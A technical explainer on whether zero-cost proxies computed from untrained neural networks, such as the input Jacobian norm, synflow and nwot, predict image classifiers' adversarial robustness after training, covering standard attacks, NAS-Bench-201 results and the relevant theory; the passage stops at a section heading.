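# Can measurements on an untrained neural network predict its adversarial robustness after training?

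## What is measured before training, and what it should predict

Adversarial robustness is a trained neural network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, where the alteration is usually a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Such a change can turn a confident correct label into a confident wrong one. Robustness depends heavily on training, but it also depends on the network's architecture (the number and kind of layers and how they connect), which exists before training.

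A zero-cost proxy (proxy for short) is a number that researchers compute from an untrained network, usually with a single batch of data, and use to rank architectures by how they will perform after training. The usual target is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the trained network classifies correctly. A correlation with robustness does not by itself justify using the same number to predict robustness. The more accurate or larger networks in a collection may also be the more robust ones, in which case a parameter count would predict robustness just as well. The correlation can also disappear under a stronger attack, a different kind of training, or a different family of architectures.

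### The untrained network

A classifier is a function $f$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. At initialisation, every weight receives a random value, typically from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's width depends on the size of the layer and is chosen to keep signals from shrinking or growing too much as they pass through the network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, an untrained network is right about one time in ten, whatever its architecture, so its answers can't be used to rank networks. A proxy can instead measure how the outputs respond to a change in the input or the weights, which depends on both the architecture and the random draw.

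Training uses a loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

### Attacks and robust accuracy

An attacker can run the same calculation on the image. The weights stay fixed, the derivative is with respect to the pixels, and the step goes uphill. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step:

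$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack size $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so researchers write $\epsilon$ as a fraction such as 1/255 or 8/255. Because the attack uses only the sign of each derivative, it moves every pixel value by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss then rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of these derivatives (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect.

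One step is a crude attack, because the direction that looks steepest at the original image may stop being steepest a little way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at each, and after each step pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

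APGD is PGD with an adaptive step size. It shortens the step when the loss stops rising and resumes from the best point so far. Square recolours square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that raise the loss. It uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients, so it can succeed where the gradients are misleading. AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of two versions of APGD, another gradient attack called FAB, and Square. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four attacks.

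Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack of a specified size. The figure cannot be interpreted without knowing both. An attack can fail to find a harmful change that exists, so weak attacks make networks look more robust than they are.

Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker may always leave an image unchanged. When attacks are very small, the two are nearly equal, so a proxy that ranks networks well by clean accuracy will also rank them well by robust accuracy, even if it measures nothing specific to robustness. When an attack is strong enough to bring every network's robust accuracy close to zero, there are hardly any differences left to predict.

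Training comes in two kinds here. Standard training uses unaltered inputs. Adversarial training attacks the inputs anew at each step and adjusts the weights to the attacked versions, which amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the image and the inner maximum is the attacker's part. If the attack inside the loop is a ten-step PGD, each update takes ten extra gradient computations on top of the usual one, and training costs roughly eleven times as much.

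Evaluating robustness also takes a lot of computation. A 20-step PGD attack on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 requires 200,000 image gradients for one network at one attack size. The collection behind much of the evidence on this subject contains 6,466 networks, so running this attack on all of them requires about 1.3 billion gradients. A proxy takes seconds to compute, and *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) argues that such fast scores matter more for robustness than for clean accuracy, partly because researchers must train every candidate and then attack it in several ways.

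### What the proxies compute

The idea of measuring networks before training comes from neural architecture search, the automated design of networks. One early method used 800 GPUs for 28 days because it trained every candidate. Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, scored candidates at initialisation instead, and in 30 seconds found a network with 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, added five more scores. Most of these came from work on pruning, which aims to find weights that a network can do without.

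None of those scores had robustness as its purpose. The norm of the input Jacobian has a different origin: as Lukasik and colleagues recount, other researchers built it into an architecture search in order to find networks that are accurate and also resist attacks. The input Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

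$$\|J(x)\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{c,i} \left(\partial f_c / \partial x_i\right)^2}$$

A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the outputs by approximately $J(x)\delta$, whose length is at most $\|J(x)\|_F$ times the length of $\delta$. A small norm therefore guarantees, to first order, that small changes to the image have small effects on the outputs.

The proxy jacov also starts from input Jacobians and does something quite different with them. It takes the Jacobian at each image in the batch, flattens it into a vector and computes the correlation between every pair of these vectors. If two images have nearly the same Jacobian, the untrained network treats them nearly alike, and the expectation is that training will have trouble telling them apart. The score compares the correlation matrix with the identity matrix, which is what wholly uncorrelated Jacobians would give. *Towards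 Less Constrained Macro-Neural Architecture Search* (2022) writes it in terms of the eigenvalues $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_V$ of the correlation matrix, with a small constant $k$ to prevent division by zero:

$$s = 10^4 \Big/ \sum_{i=1}^{V} \left[ \log(\sigma_i + k) + (\sigma_i + k)^{-1} \right]$$

For example, if the Jacobians of two images are uncorrelated, both eigenvalues are 1, the sum is 2 and the score is 5,000. If their correlation is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, the sum rises to about 8.9 and the score drops to about 1,130. A variant named epe-nas computes the correlations separately for each class, on the reasoning that an untrained network should separate images of different classes but may treat images of the same class alike.

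The proxy nwot, from the later version of the paper by Mellor and colleagues, pursues the same intuition without any derivatives. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive value on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For a given image each unit is either active (1) or inactive (0), so the whole network produces a binary code $c_i$ for image $i$. Two images with the same code lie in the same linear region: between them the network acts as a single linear map, and separating them is hard. With $N_A$ units and $d_H$ the number of places in which two codes differ, the method fills a matrix with the number of places in which they agree, and takes the logarithm of its determinant:

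$$K_{ij} = N_A - d_H(c_i, c_j), \qquad s = \log |K|$$

With two images and four units, the matrix is [[4, 3], [3, 4]] if the codes differ in one place. Its determinant is 16 − 9 = 7, so the score is log 7 = 1.95. If the codes differ in all four places, the matrix is [[4, 0], [0, 4]] and the score is log 16 = 2.77. If the codes are identical, the determinant is zero and the score is minus infinity.

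To check how much nwot depends on chance, Mellor and colleagues recomputed it for ten architectures of differing quality over 20 random initialisations. The scores varied somewhat, but the better architectures stayed distinguishable. Replacing the photographs with random noise also made little difference, so they concluded that the score reflects the architecture more than the data.

A second group of scores uses derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The simplest, grad-norm, adds up the Euclidean norms of these gradients, layer by layer, after one batch:

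$$\text{grad-norm} = \sum_l \left\| \partial L / \partial \theta_l \right\|_2$$

The pruning scores weigh each gradient by the weight it belongs to. Removing a weight means setting it to zero, and to first order this changes the loss by the weight times its gradient. That product, in absolute value and summed over the network, is snip. The score grasp approximates the change in the size of the gradient, where snip approximates the change in the loss, and for this it needs the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The score fisher applies the same idea to the activations $z$, the intermediate values that the network computes on its way to an answer, and squares the products:

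$$\text{snip} = \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\, \theta_i \right| \qquad \text{grasp} = -\sum_i \left( H \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} \right)_i \theta_i \qquad \text{fisher} = \sum_j \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\, z_j \right)^2$$

The formula for synflow looks similar, but it involves neither images nor labels. It replaces every weight by its absolute value, feeds in an input made up entirely of ones, and uses the sum of the outputs, $R$, in place of the loss:

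$$\text{synflow} = \sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta_i}\, \theta_i$$

In a network that is a chain of two positive weights, $a$ and $b$, $R = ab$, each weight contributes $ab$, and the synflow score is $2ab$. A parallel path with weights $c$ and $d$ adds $2cd$. Extra paths can only raise the score, so synflow tends to grow with the size of the network. *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (2022), a post in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, cites a proof to this effect and describes synflow as something of a soft parameter counter.

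Another candidate is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures how sharply the loss bends in its most curved direction. The second derivatives can be taken with respect to the weights, as in grasp, or the pixels. With pixels, a large eigenvalue means that the loss can rise faster under an attack than its slope alone would suggest. For this score, Lukasik and colleagues repeat the argument that a network in a flat minimum of the loss is harder to fool than one in a sharp minimum. An untrained network is not in a minimum, so the argument holds at initialisation only if some of the architecture's early curvature remains after training.

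The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the matrix of inner products between the weight gradients of a network's outputs at pairs of inputs:

$$\Theta(x_i, x_j) = \left\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i),\, \nabla_\theta f(x_j) \right\rangle$$

Each entry of the kernel matrix indicates how far a small training step on image $x_j$ moves the output on image $x_i$. The matrix's eigenvalues determine how fast the network learns. With a squared loss and small steps, the part of the error that lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ after $t$ steps of size $\eta$, as long as the kernel stays roughly constant. A common proxy is therefore the condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. A high value means the network learns some patterns much faster than others.

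The last measurements are simple counts of the network's parameters (weights) and of the arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in one pass of one image. These counts are exact, do not depend on the random draw of initial weights, and can be computed without building the network. Some comparisons also include the norm of the untrained weights (l2-norm), the product of weights and gradients without the absolute value (plain), and zen, which feeds random inputs to a network with random weights to estimate how complex a function it can express.

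The literature often sorts these scores into families, and one family label, "Jacobian-based", is misleading. Lukasik and colleagues, following an earlier benchmark, apply it to the Jacobian norm, jacov, epe-nas, nwot and grad-norm. The Jacobian norm measures sensitivity to a small change in one image. Jacov and nwot measure how differently the network treats distinct images, which are far apart in pixel terms. Grad-norm is based on derivatives with respect to the weights, so it does not directly involve the input Jacobian.

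Doubling all the weights of the final linear layer doubles the Jacobian norm but leaves the correlations in jacov and the binary codes in nwot unchanged. Every label the network assigns also stays the same, because the same class still has the highest score, so the network's true robustness does not change. An attack's success depends on sensitivity relative to the margin by which the correct class leads, and an untrained network has no meaningful margin. A finding that "Jacobian-based" proxies predict robustness could therefore refer to a mechanism with an evident link to attacks or to one that concerns the ease of learning.

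The scores also differ in the data they require. *NEAR* (2024) points out that snip, grasp, fisher and grad-norm require labels. The Jacobian norm, jacov and nwot require only images. High values are supposed to be good for jacov, nwot and synflow, while low values are supposed to be good for the Jacobian norm, the Hessian eigenvalue and the NTK condition number.

### Two collections of architectures

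Whether a proxy works depends on the search space, the fixed set of architectures being searched or compared. According to the survey by White, Safari and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architecture Search*, common search spaces range from a few thousand architectures to more than $10^{20}$. In the most popular type, the cell-based search space, the designer fixes an outer skeleton and varies only a small module, the cell, which the skeleton repeats many times.

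NAS-Bench-201 is small enough for exhaustive study. Its cell has four nodes, which hold intermediate images, and six edges between them. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, or "zero", which cuts the edge. That gives $5^6$ = 15,625 architectures, of which only 6,466 are distinct, because cutting one edge can make the choice on another irrelevant. NAS-Bench-201 reports the clean accuracy of every architecture after training on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (the same format with 100 classes) and on ImageNet16-120 (ImageNet photographs reduced to 16×16 pixels, in 120 classes). Other groups have since attacked the trained networks and published the results.

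NAS-Bench-201's small search space makes it convenient but also limits it. Width and depth are fixed, so the parameter count depends only on the choice of operations, mainly the number of 3×3 convolutions. This makes it hard to separate the effects of network size and operation type. The benchmark also includes cells with most of their edges cut, which perform very badly, and a proxy can easily achieve a high correlation by distinguishing these from working networks.

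The DARTS search space has two cells, a normal cell and a reduction cell that halves the image resolution. Each cell has eight edges, with eight possible operations per edge, and each node chooses which earlier nodes to take input from. This gives about $10^{18}$ architectures. Even with a proxy that takes one second per architecture, scoring them all would take about 30 billion years. Evidence from this space therefore comes from samples of perhaps a hundred or a thousand trained networks, or from the few that a search algorithm selected.

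### How far two rankings agree

Architecture search depends more on ranking networks correctly than on predicting their exact scores, so most studies report a rank correlation. *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (2023) names Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho as the usual choices. Both range from −1 (exactly reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order).

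Suppose a proxy gives five architectures the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and after training their robust accuracies turn out to be 22, 31, 27, 40 and 35%. Kendall's tau considers all ten pairs. In eight of them the architecture with the higher score is also the more robust; in two (31 against 27, and 40 against 35) it is the less robust. Tau is the difference divided by the total, (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's rho compares ranks. The robust accuracies have the ranks 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4, so four architectures are off by one place and the squared differences add up to 4. The formula is

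$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 4}{5 \cdot 24} = 0.8$$

The same data yield a tau of 0.6 and a rho of 0.8, and published figures show a similar gap. For synflow and CIFAR-10 accuracy on NAS-Bench-201, Abdelfattah and colleagues report a rho of 0.74, while *Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) reports a tau of 0.58, which does not mean that the proxy got worse.

If there are no ties, the probability that the proxy orders a random pair of networks correctly is (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 0.6 means it orders 80% of pairs correctly, and a tau of 0.2 means 60%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Neither measure distinguishes errors at the bottom of the ranking from errors at the top, where a designer would choose a network.

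Some studies feed several proxies into a regression that predicts the accuracy itself. They report R-squared, which is one minus the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average. In the example, the average robust accuracy is 31% and the squared deviations from it add up to 194. The best straight line through the five points predicts 20.5 plus 3.5 times the score. Its squared errors add up to 71.5, so R-squared is 1 − 71.5/194 = 0.63. Test R-squared is computed on architectures that were not used to fit the regression. It is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average every time. A high R-squared for a combination of proxies doesn't show how well any one of them predicts robustness. Fitting the regression also requires networks that have already been trained and attacked, so the procedure as a whole is not free of training.

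### How well proxies predict clean accuracy

Most of these scores are used mainly to predict accuracy after training and only secondarily to predict robustness, and their record on accuracy is mixed. Early results on NAS-Bench-201 looked strong. Among the scores that Abdelfattah and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, synflow had the highest rank correlation with accuracy (rho 0.74), followed by jacov (0.73), grad-norm and snip (both 0.58), grasp (0.48) and fisher (0.36). A majority vote of synflow, jacov and snip reached 0.82, compared with 0.61 for a conventional shortcut that trains each network briefly at reduced size. The correlations were lower on other search spaces. Synflow's rho was 0.37 on NAS-Bench-101, a larger space of image classifiers, and jacov's was −0.38 on a set of speech-recognition networks.

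The ICLR Blog Track article kept the architectures fixed and changed the data. Across 1,000 networks from NAS-Bench-201, synflow had a rho of 0.79 with accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the parameter count had 0.73. Both correlations fell to roughly zero on a synthetic dataset of random images labeled by random networks. Both scores ignore the data, so they rank the architectures identically for every task. The true ranking differs between tasks, so the correlations had to change. Across all the search spaces and tasks in the article, the operation count had the best mean rank among eight scores.

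Later work has improved the best scores without removing this difficulty. Krishnakumar, White and colleagues ran 13 proxies on 28 tasks in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, summarise the result by saying that the proxies generalise poorly and that parameter and operation counts sometimes do better than more elaborate metrics. The August 2026 comparison by Lai and colleagues covers about twenty scores. Its size space holds the cell fixed and varies the number of channels, while its DARTS-type networks vary in width and depth. Some of its values of Kendall's tau are given below.

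| Score | NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | Size space, CIFAR-10 | DARTS-type networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| nwot | 0.604 | 0.430 | 0.480 |
| synflow | 0.581 | 0.610 | −0.001 |
| grad-norm | 0.466 | 0.524 | 0.227 |
| Parameter count | 0.576 | 0.190 | 0.493 |
| Operation count | 0.541 | 0.530 | 0.500 |
| Bi-EZP (combination) | 0.809 | 0.792 | 0.621 |

On NAS-Bench-201, the correlation for nwot is 0.03 higher than for the parameter count. Mellor and colleagues had measured 0.574 for nwot on the same space and dataset, so two measurements of nwot differ by as much as nwot and the parameter count do. On the DARTS-type networks, both counts have higher correlations than nwot. The correlation for the NTK condition number changes sign, from −0.35 on NAS-Bench-201 to 0.20 on the size space, so a designer who relied on the first result would tend to rank worse networks higher on the size space.

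The combination in the last row does much better everywhere. It blends four proxies using a formula that a language model proposed and an optimiser tuned on the known accuracies of architectures sampled from the benchmark. Lai and colleagues say that the discovery phase is not training-free.

The newest single scores may also partly reflect model size. Peng and colleagues count the distinct activation patterns that a batch produces. They report a rho of 0.93 between this count and the CIFAR-10 accuracy of DARTS networks when the batch has 8 images, but only 0.65 when it has 128. They acknowledge that zero-cost scores tend to favour larger models.

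Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have been studied much less. Casarin, Escalera and Lanz (2025) observe in *L-SWAG* that the leading proxies are mostly tied to well-established convolutional search spaces, and they offer a score that also covers vision transformers. Peng and colleagues tested 500 small BERT-type language models. Their own score reached a rho of 0.71 with performance on a set of language tasks, compared with 0.65 for the parameter count. Only one of the eight other proxies did better than the parameter count, by 0.01.

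## The Jacobian norm and loss curvature on 6,466 networks

Among the scores in use, the norm of the input Jacobian has the most direct theoretical link to adversarial attacks. It and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian are the two scores that researchers have computed on all 6,466 distinct networks of NAS-Bench-201 and compared with robust accuracy under four attacks. The theory applies to the trained network under attack, but a proxy is measured before training. Most of the difficulty is in inferring the trained network's Jacobian norm from the untrained network's.

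### From an attack to a gradient norm

FGSM raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives with respect to the pixels. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule. If an attacker may choose any change $\delta$ whose size in the $\ell_p$ norm is at most $\epsilon$, then to first order

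$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta) - L(x) \;\approx\; \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

A limit on the change to each pixel corresponds to $p = \infty$ and therefore $q = 1$, the L1 norm, which is the sum of absolute values. A limit on the Euclidean length of the change corresponds to $p = q = 2$.

The L1 norm appears because the attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that every change raises the loss, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel. If all $d$ derivatives have the same magnitude $g$, the attack raises the loss by $\epsilon g d$, while random changes of the same size move it by about $\epsilon g \sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the attack changes the loss about 55 times as much as noise does.

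The Jacobian contains the derivatives of the outputs, not of the loss. If $q_k$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$, and $y$ is the correct class, the usual cross-entropy loss gives

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k q_k \left( \nabla_x f_k - \nabla_x f_y \right)$$

In an untrained network on CIFAR-10, every $q_k$ is near 1/10, so the loss gradient is roughly a fixed mixture of the Jacobian's rows, and the two norms carry much the same information. This stops being true once training brings the probability of the correct class near 1, because the other $q_k$ are then close to zero and the loss gradient is small, however large the Jacobian is. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (Wu and Li, 2024) gives this as the reason for penalising the Jacobian in training instead of the loss gradient.

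Wu and Li also derive which norm of the Jacobian matches each type of attack. Under a per-pixel limit of $\epsilon$, the first-order rise in the cross-entropy loss is at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of the Jacobian. The Frobenius norm matches attacks with a Euclidean limit. The attacks on NAS-Bench-201 have a per-pixel limit, but researchers scored the networks there with the Frobenius norm, which is strictly speaking the wrong one. The mismatch probably matters little, because the L1 and L2 norms of the loss gradient were almost exactly proportional in the trained CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

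Whether the label changes depends on the margin of the correct class as well as on the slope. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, put both into one bound. To first order, the smallest change that fools the network has a Euclidean length of at least

$$\frac{\min_{k \neq y} \left| f_y(x) - f_k(x) \right|}{\sqrt{2}\, \|J(x)\|_F}$$

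A network with a larger Jacobian norm can have a better robustness guarantee if its margin is large enough. With a margin of 4 and a norm of 2, the bound is 1.41, while with a margin of 9 and a norm of 3, it is 2.12. Training increases the margin because a larger margin lowers the cross-entropy loss. A proxy computed at initialisation measures only the Jacobian norm before training.

Even in trained networks, the Jacobian norm may not reflect a difference in robustness when it is measured on unaltered images. Jakubovitz and Giryes report average norms for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On clean images, the norm was 0.140 after standard training and 0.141 after adversarial training. On images altered by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, it was 0.188 after standard training and 0.143 after adversarial training.

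The best evidence that first-order effects explain much of what attacks do comes from an experiment on a single architecture. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 many times, using some methods that penalise gradients and others that train on attacked images, and varied the strength of each. They then measured adversarial vulnerability, the share of images whose label an attack can change, using PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255). Vulnerability was nearly a function of the average norm of the loss gradient, regardless of the training method.

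All of those networks shared one architecture and differed in their training, whereas a proxy has to predict differences between architectures trained the same way. This requires that the relation between gradient norm and vulnerability extend across architectures, and that the architectures with smaller norms at initialisation still have smaller norms after training. The Taylor expansion does not support the second assumption, because it describes a single network with fixed weights.

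The same experiments also give reason to doubt it. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum improved test accuracy slightly but severely damaged robustness. The same architecture, with the same norm at initialisation, can therefore end up more or less robust depending on when training stops.

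### What random initialisation fixes in advance

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, under common initialisations, the L1 norm of an untrained network's loss gradient grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and hardly depends on the network's layout. This suggests that the gradient norm before training is of little use for ranking architectures.

A single linear unit connected to all $d$ inputs shows why. The usual initialization gives each weight a variance of $1/d$ to keep the signal at a constant size, so a typical weight has magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The absolute values of the $d$ weights then add up to a total on the order of $d \cdot 1/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$.

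If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, their average absolute value is $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, so for CIFAR-10 the absolute weights sum to about 44. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attack of size 8/255 (0.031) can therefore move the output by about 1.4. That is nearly three times the output's typical size, which is around 0.5 if the root mean square of the pixel values is 0.5. Random changes of the same size would move the output by about 0.03.

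In a deep network, the derivative of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all the paths from the pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or nothing if a ReLU on the path is inactive. Under He initialisation, the standard choice for ReLU networks, a weight into a unit with $m$ inputs has variance $2/m$. The theory assumes that each ReLU is active half the time, so each step along a path multiplies the path's expected squared contribution by $1/m$.

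In a network with 4 inputs, hidden layers of 3 and 5 units, and one output, each input has 3 × 5 = 15 paths to the output. Each path contributes 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/60 on average, so the expected squared derivative is 15/60 = 1/4. If the hidden layers are widened to 100 and 50 units, there are 5,000 paths, each contributing 1/20,000 on average, and the result is still 1/4. The initialisation shrinks the weights just enough to offset the extra paths, so the result depends only on the number of inputs. The same is true of convolutions, with or without strides (steps of more than one pixel, which shrink the image).

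The squared derivatives of one output over all $d$ inputs therefore add up to 1 in expectation. For a classifier with ten outputs, the expected squared Frobenius norm is 10, which corresponds to a norm of roughly 3.2, whatever the network's width or depth. The L1 norm of the gradient depends on the image size and grows as $\sqrt{d}$. An ImageNet16-120 image has 768 inputs, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 28, half the value for CIFAR-10. A 224×224 photograph has 150,528 inputs, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. Two architectures that receive the same images therefore get the same prediction.

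This dependence on image size at initialisation persists after standard training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, and trained networks of very similar structure and equal parameter count on each size. The trained networks' gradients still grew in line with $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability rose with them, while clean accuracy stayed the same. However, all the architectures share this dependence, so it can't help to choose between them.

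The gradient norm of an untrained network can distinguish architectures only through features that violate the theorem's assumptions. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues name two, residual connections and average pooling. A residual or skip connection adds a layer's input to its output without a random weight. If two branches each preserve the size of the gradient and are uncorrelated, their sum has a gradient about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so added branches should raise the norm unless normalisation corrects for it. Average pooling shrinks the gradient because its weights are fixed at $1/a$ for a window of $a$ values, which is smaller than the typical random weight of $1/\sqrt{a}$. A layer of non-overlapping 2×2 windows halves the gradient.

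These features vary in NAS-Bench-201. The theorem on pooling doesn't apply exactly, because the windows inside the cell overlap, but the Jacobian norms of the 6,466 untrained networks should still differ, mainly according to which operations the cell contains. The cell's description already lists those operations, so identifying them doesn't require computing a gradient. A correlation between the norm and robustness doesn't by itself show whether the norm adds any information to that list.

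The theorem also concerns orders of magnitude. A factor of two between architectures is negligible at that scale, but differences of that size decide a ranking. A theory in which topology barely matters is therefore consistent with the wide differences in robustness among NAS-Bench-201 networks of equal size.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction for average pooling on trained networks. They built CIFAR-10 networks from six convolutional blocks, with a layer that reduces the image size after every second block. This layer took the average in one version, took the maximum in another, and skipped positions (striding) in a third. They trained 20 networks of each version. Clean accuracies were all very close, and the networks with average pooling were more robust, as the theory at initialisation had implied, though less so than it had implied. Their gradients were about ten times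 as large after training as at the start, which did not happen in the strided networks. The order of the architectures survived training, but a comparison of only three designs is modest support for using the initial norm to rank thousands.

### Adversarial examples before any training

A related line of theory shows that networks with random weights already have adversarial examples in most of the cases researchers have been able to analyse. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this for networks in which every layer is narrower than the one before. For most random weights and most inputs $x$, a change of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to produce an adversarial example, and gradient-based methods will find it. Bubeck and three colleagues then proved the result for two-layer networks in general. Bartlett, Bubeck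 and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended it to any fixed number of layers, over a large range of widths.

The argument starts from a random linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $w$ points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given image, so the magnitude of $f(x)$ is only about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, while the slope in the steepest direction is $\|w\|$. The distance to the nearest point where $f$ changes sign is the magnitude divided by the slope, or about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. Bartlett and colleagues show that a random ReLU network of fixed depth is close enough to linear in a fairly large neighbourhood of $x$ for the same reasoning to apply.

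On CIFAR-10 this distance is about 1/55 of the image's length. For an image with a root mean square of 0.5, that is roughly 2.3/255 per pixel if the change is spread evenly. This calculation leaves out constants that grow with depth. An untrained classifier of ordinary design is thus already about as easy to fool as it will be after training. The proofs cover nearly all network shapes, so they explain why vulnerability is so common but give no reason to expect one architecture to be less vulnerable than another.

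Very deep networks are the exception. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if the number of layers grows as a power of the input dimension, the random network computes an almost constant function, so small changes to the input have very little effect and adversarial examples are unlikely. How sensitivity declines between these two extremes is unknown. The paper also leaves open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of random ones. The theory would apply to robustness after training only if they do.

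A low Jacobian norm can mean that a network ignores its input. Such a network computes a constant function and has a norm of zero, the best possible score. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observe that shrinking the initial weights would also lower the gradients, but it would extinguish the signal and make deep networks impossible to train. In NAS-Bench-201, the cells that rank highest on a score that rewards insensitivity are those with so many edges cut that no information gets through.

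### The attacks on NAS-Bench-201

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, by Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, supplied the data for a large-scale test. It used the trained weights that NAS-Bench-201 provides for every distinct architecture on its three image datasets, 19,398 networks in all. Each network had 200 epochs (passes over the training images) of standard training on images altered only by random flips and crops.

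Jung and colleagues attacked every network with FGSM at eleven sizes: 0.1/255, 0.5/255, each whole number from 1/255 to 8/255, and 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image entirely. They ran PGD, APGD and Square at seven sizes each between 0.1/255 and 8/255, with 100 steps for APGD and 5,000 for Square. That is 32 evaluations per network and about 620,000 in all. They did not run the full AutoAttack ensemble, so the dataset does not include the share of images that withstand it. The dataset does include the networks' confidence, the exact pattern of their mistakes, and their accuracy on CIFAR images degraded by 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as noise or low contrast.

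The ranking of architectures by robustness depends on which of the four attacks is used. Jung and colleagues found that rankings agree more closely between different sizes of the same attack than between different attacks, and concluded that architectures differ in which attack they are susceptible to. So a proxy could predict robustness to one attack but not to another.

An experiment with conventional search methods, which train and test candidates and so are not proxies, gives an idea of how much this matters. One such method, local search, starts from an architecture and keeps moving to a better neighbour. Jung and colleagues ran it 100 times to maximise clean accuracy and 100 times to maximise robust accuracy under FGSM at 1/255. The table gives the average CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of the architectures it found, with all attacks at 1/255. The top row gives the best accuracy that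 any architecture in the space achieves in each column, so its entries may come from different architectures.

| Selection | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in each column | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |
| Search on clean accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| Search on FGSM accuracy | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |

The search on FGSM accuracy finds architectures within 0.14 points of the best possible result under FGSM. Under APGD, the same architectures are 31 points below the best and about 4 points above those chosen for clean accuracy. Under Square, they are no better than those chosen for clean accuracy. Knowing almost exactly which networks do best under FGSM is therefore of little use for finding the one that does best under a stronger attack of the same size, so a high correlation with FGSM accuracy is weak evidence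 that a proxy predicts robustness to stronger attacks.

### What the two scores predicted

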